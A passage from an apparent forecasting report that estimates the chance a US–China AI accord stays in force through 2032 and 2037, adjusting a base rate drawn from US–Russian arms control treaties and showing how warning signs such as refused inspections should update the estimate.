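The forecast multiplies the breakdown rate by 1.5 for an executive agreement. This figure is a judgement that gives some weight to Nyarko's result but assumes that much of the gap between treaties and executive agreements comes from expiries and from the kinds of promise that presidents send to the Senate.

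### The chance that the accord never takes effect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked for what separates the agreements that states ratify from those they only sign. The number of verification measures made no significant difference, and neither did dispute procedures or whether the agreement had two parties or many. If anything, more demanding verification went with a slightly smaller gap between signing and ratifying. They conclude that domestic politics probably matters most. In the United States the obstacle is the Senate, and in China it is more often strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. They add that a long wait leaves time for a new government to take office and change its country's position.

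The ratification gap is the share of signatories that have not ratified, so it can't be used as the probability that an accord never takes effect. A treaty can work for decades without those states. The Outer Space Treaty has a gap of 27% and has been in force since 1967. The null result on treaty design is also weak evidence, because a few agreements account for most of the gap.

The US–Russian record allows a more direct estimate. The two governments signed the ten agreements on the list and four others, such as SALT II, that never took effect. Of these fourteen, seven were in force within five years of signature and eight within ten. If the AI accord needed Senate approval, its chance of being in force after ten years would be about 57%, before allowing for any breakdown.

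An executive agreement can take effect on signature. The forecast puts the chance of this at 95%, which is a judgement. The remaining 5% allows for a lawsuit, a vote in Congress to block funding, or a dispute between the two governments over differing translations of the text.

### Verification, technology and leaders

**Verification.** Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI, or which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, because large data centres are hard to hide, but the governments would still argue about chips rented abroad and what counts as one training run.

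Such arguments threaten a treaty most when a government wants the banned weapon, and in this case both governments do. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The forecast multiplies the rate by 1.2, which is again a judgement.

**Technology.** A cap on computing power limits AI less as methods become more efficient, and either country could pull ahead in chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, while Trump said China would make its own if the United States refused to sell. An accord signed while one side believes it is far ahead will be harder to maintain when that belief changes.

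However, no treaty on the list broke down within ten years of signature. To balance these two considerations, the forecast leaves the rate unchanged for the first five years and multiplies it by 1.5 for the next five. This is the least supported of the adjustments, because the list provides little evidence about how fast an AI accord would age.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would have no trouble while the two of them remained in power (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump leaves office in January 2029, and Xi is 73. The American presidents who left arms control treaties all left agreements that another president had signed, so the accord would probably be safest until Trump leaves.

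The base rate already includes the risk from ordinary changes of government, because the treaties on the list went through many of them. Raising it for every election would count that risk twice. The forecast adds only a one-time chance, judged to be 5%, that the next president drops the accord because it was a personal arrangement between Trump and Xi.

### The forecast

Each row in the next table adds one adjustment to those above it.

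| Step | Yearly rate | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate with half weight on the years before 2000 | 3.0% | 86% | 74% |
| Executive agreement: rate × 1.5 | 4.5% | 80% | 64% |
| Hard to verify: rate × 1.2 | 5.4% | 76% | 58% |
| Faster ageing: rate × 1.5 in years six to ten | 5.4%, then 8.1% | 76% | 51% |
| One-off 5% risk from the new president in 2029 | | 73% | 48% |
| 5% chance of never taking effect | | 69% | 46% |

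The accord has about a 70% chance of still binding both governments in 2032 and a little under a 50% chance in 2037. Giving the older decades full weight changes these figures to 72% and 52%, and giving them no weight changes them to 64% and 38%. The ten-year estimate therefore varies by 14 points depending on that weight, compared with 10 before the adjustments. Other choices affect it more. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time while keeping the rest of the forecast the same.

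| Choice | More durable option | Less durable option | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accord requires | Reporting incidents | A cap on computing power | 90% or 46% |
| Extra risk of an executive agreement | None | Nyarko's full ratio, 3.3 | 58% or 21% |
| End date | None | Five years, with an even chance of renewal | 46% or 23% |
| Extra risk from weak verification | None | Rate doubles | 52% or 29% |
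| Ageing in years six to ten | Rate stays the same | Rate triples | 53% or 31% |
| Weight on the years before 2000 | 1 | 0 | 52% or 38% |
| One-off risk in 2029 | None | 20% | 48% or 39% |

How long an accord lasts depends most on what it requires. The five US–Russian agreements on hotlines, incidents at sea and advance notices have gone about 245 treaty-years without a breakdown. Adding half a breakdown, as before, gives a breakdown rate of 0.2% a year and a 98% chance of lasting ten years. The table uses a lower figure of 90%, which is a judgement, because China has let talks stop without renouncing anything, as it did after the nuclear talks of November 2023. An incident channel could remain legally in force even if nobody answered it.

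The end date also deserves more attention than it usually gets. Washington and Beijing have lately preferred short terms. In September they extended their trade truce by only two months, and it runs out again in January. An AI accord with similarly short terms would come up for renewal many times in ten years, and each time either side could ask for something else in return. If the accord has a two-year term, a forecaster should set aside most of the calculation above and estimate the chance of renewal.

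Sending the accord to the Senate would remove the extra risk of an executive agreement but add the risk that it never takes effect. Based on the record of the fourteen signed agreements, the chance that the accord is in force and unbroken is about 40% after five years and 35% after ten, both lower than for an executive agreement. But a treaty that the Senate had already approved would have a 61% chance of lasting ten years, so a forecaster should give a much higher estimate just after ratification than at signature.

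### Does the nuclear record apply to AI?

Averaging several reference classes works for duration as well as for negotiating time. If the ten agreements get half the weight (a 74% chance of lasting ten years), the hostile years alone get 30% (a 54% chance), and Nyarko's executive agreements get 20% (an 85% chance), the average is 70%, only four points below the figure for the ten agreements. Mixing classes protects against one badly chosen class, but the weights are as much a matter of judgement as the era weight.

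The forecaster who used this method to estimate negotiating time also gave about a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, an agreement on AI training would be in force or the parties would mostly be following it. This estimate assumes that widespread fear of AI catastrophe produced the agreement. Using 70% instead of 95% in the forecast would lower the ten-year chance to 34%. An accord that came out of a friendly summit, without such fear behind it, could take effect more easily but also be easier to abandon.

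Several writers doubt that the Cold War is a guide at all. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, argues that the American and Chinese technology blocs resemble NATO and the Warsaw Pact but are tied together by trade in a way the old blocs never were. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and countries such as Singapore work with both sides. These ties could make an accord last longer, since each side can use trade to punish the other for leaving. They could equally make it less durable, because a dispute over chips or gallium could spread to an unrelated accord. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures.

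Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to another difference: companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. A government might therefore leave an AI accord because its firms were losing business to a third country, a pressure that hardly affected missile treaties. China's aims are also divided. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina's forum on the May 2026 summit, sees a real incentive for Beijing to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication, but expects Beijing to also speed up the deployment of AI agents.

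These objections are mostly sound and justify wide ranges, but they don't supply a better number. Someone who rejects the nuclear record completely still needs an estimate of how often rival governments abandon agreements, and the other records cover organisations and routine agreements whose members are mostly on good terms. The sensible response is to keep the nuclear base rate, trust it less, and change the forecast quickly when something relevant happens.

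### Warning signs and how early they came

Each of the five breakdowns on the list came after some warning. The next table shows the time from each warning to the breakdown date given in the list.

| Sign | Lead time before a breakdown | Times it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One side formally finds a breach | INF: 4½ years; Open Skies: over two years; New START: three weeks | The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk |
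| A party refuses inspections or flights | Open Skies: 14 months; New START: six months | Several disputes over Open Skies flights from 2010 |
| A meeting fails or a party calls it off | CFE: six months; New START: under three months | The Soviet walkout from missile talks in 1983 |
| A leader threatens or announces an exit | CFE: eight months; INF: 3½ months | Most threats to leave international organisations |
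| Formal notice of withdrawal | ABM and Open Skies: six months | None |

Findings of a breach are the earliest warning signs and the least precise. A government can stay in an accord for years after finding a breach, or it can find one because it already wants to leave. Refused inspections and cancelled meetings are more useful because they show that a party has stopped doing something. Formal notice of withdrawal is nearly conclusive, since no government on the list has taken its notice back, but Russia suspended New START without giving notice first.

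In one scenario, the accord is still in force in mid-2030 and the new American president has kept it. Surviving those three years alone raises its chance of reaching 2037 from 46% to 60%, because its riskiest early dates have passed. One government then closes its data centres to the other's inspectors.

In the nuclear record, five agreements gave the parties on-site inspections or observation flights, for about 74 treaty-years in all. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended long before it broke down. The CFE Treaty, Open Skies and New START broke down while those rights still applied, and refusals came within 14 months before the last two breakdowns. In the remaining years, the parties refused or stopped inspections about five times without a breakdown following, or in roughly 7% of treaty-years. A refusal is therefore about ten times as common shortly before a breakdown (two in three) as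 in an ordinary year (7%). Because this comparison rests on seven events, chosen partly with hindsight, the update uses a ratio of five instead, a figure set by judgement.

Before the news, the chance of a breakdown within a year was 5.2%, or odds of 0.055 to 1. To update, multiply the odds by the ratio:

0.055 × 5 = 0.28, which is a probability of about 22%.

The accord's chance of reaching its fifth anniversary in 2032 falls from 90% to 74%, and its chance of reaching 2037 falls from 60% to 50%. With the unreduced ratio of ten, the one-year risk would be 36%. Both sets of figures assume that the risk returns to normal if the accord survives the year, which would be reasonable only if the inspectors had gone back in.

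Suppose the same government calls off a meeting of the accord's commission three months later. The forecaster should raise the chance of an exit by less than another factor of five, to perhaps one in three, because both events probably come from the same quarrel, as similar events did under New START in 2022. But if the government gives formal notice, the forecaster should drop the base rate and put the chance of an exit above 90%.
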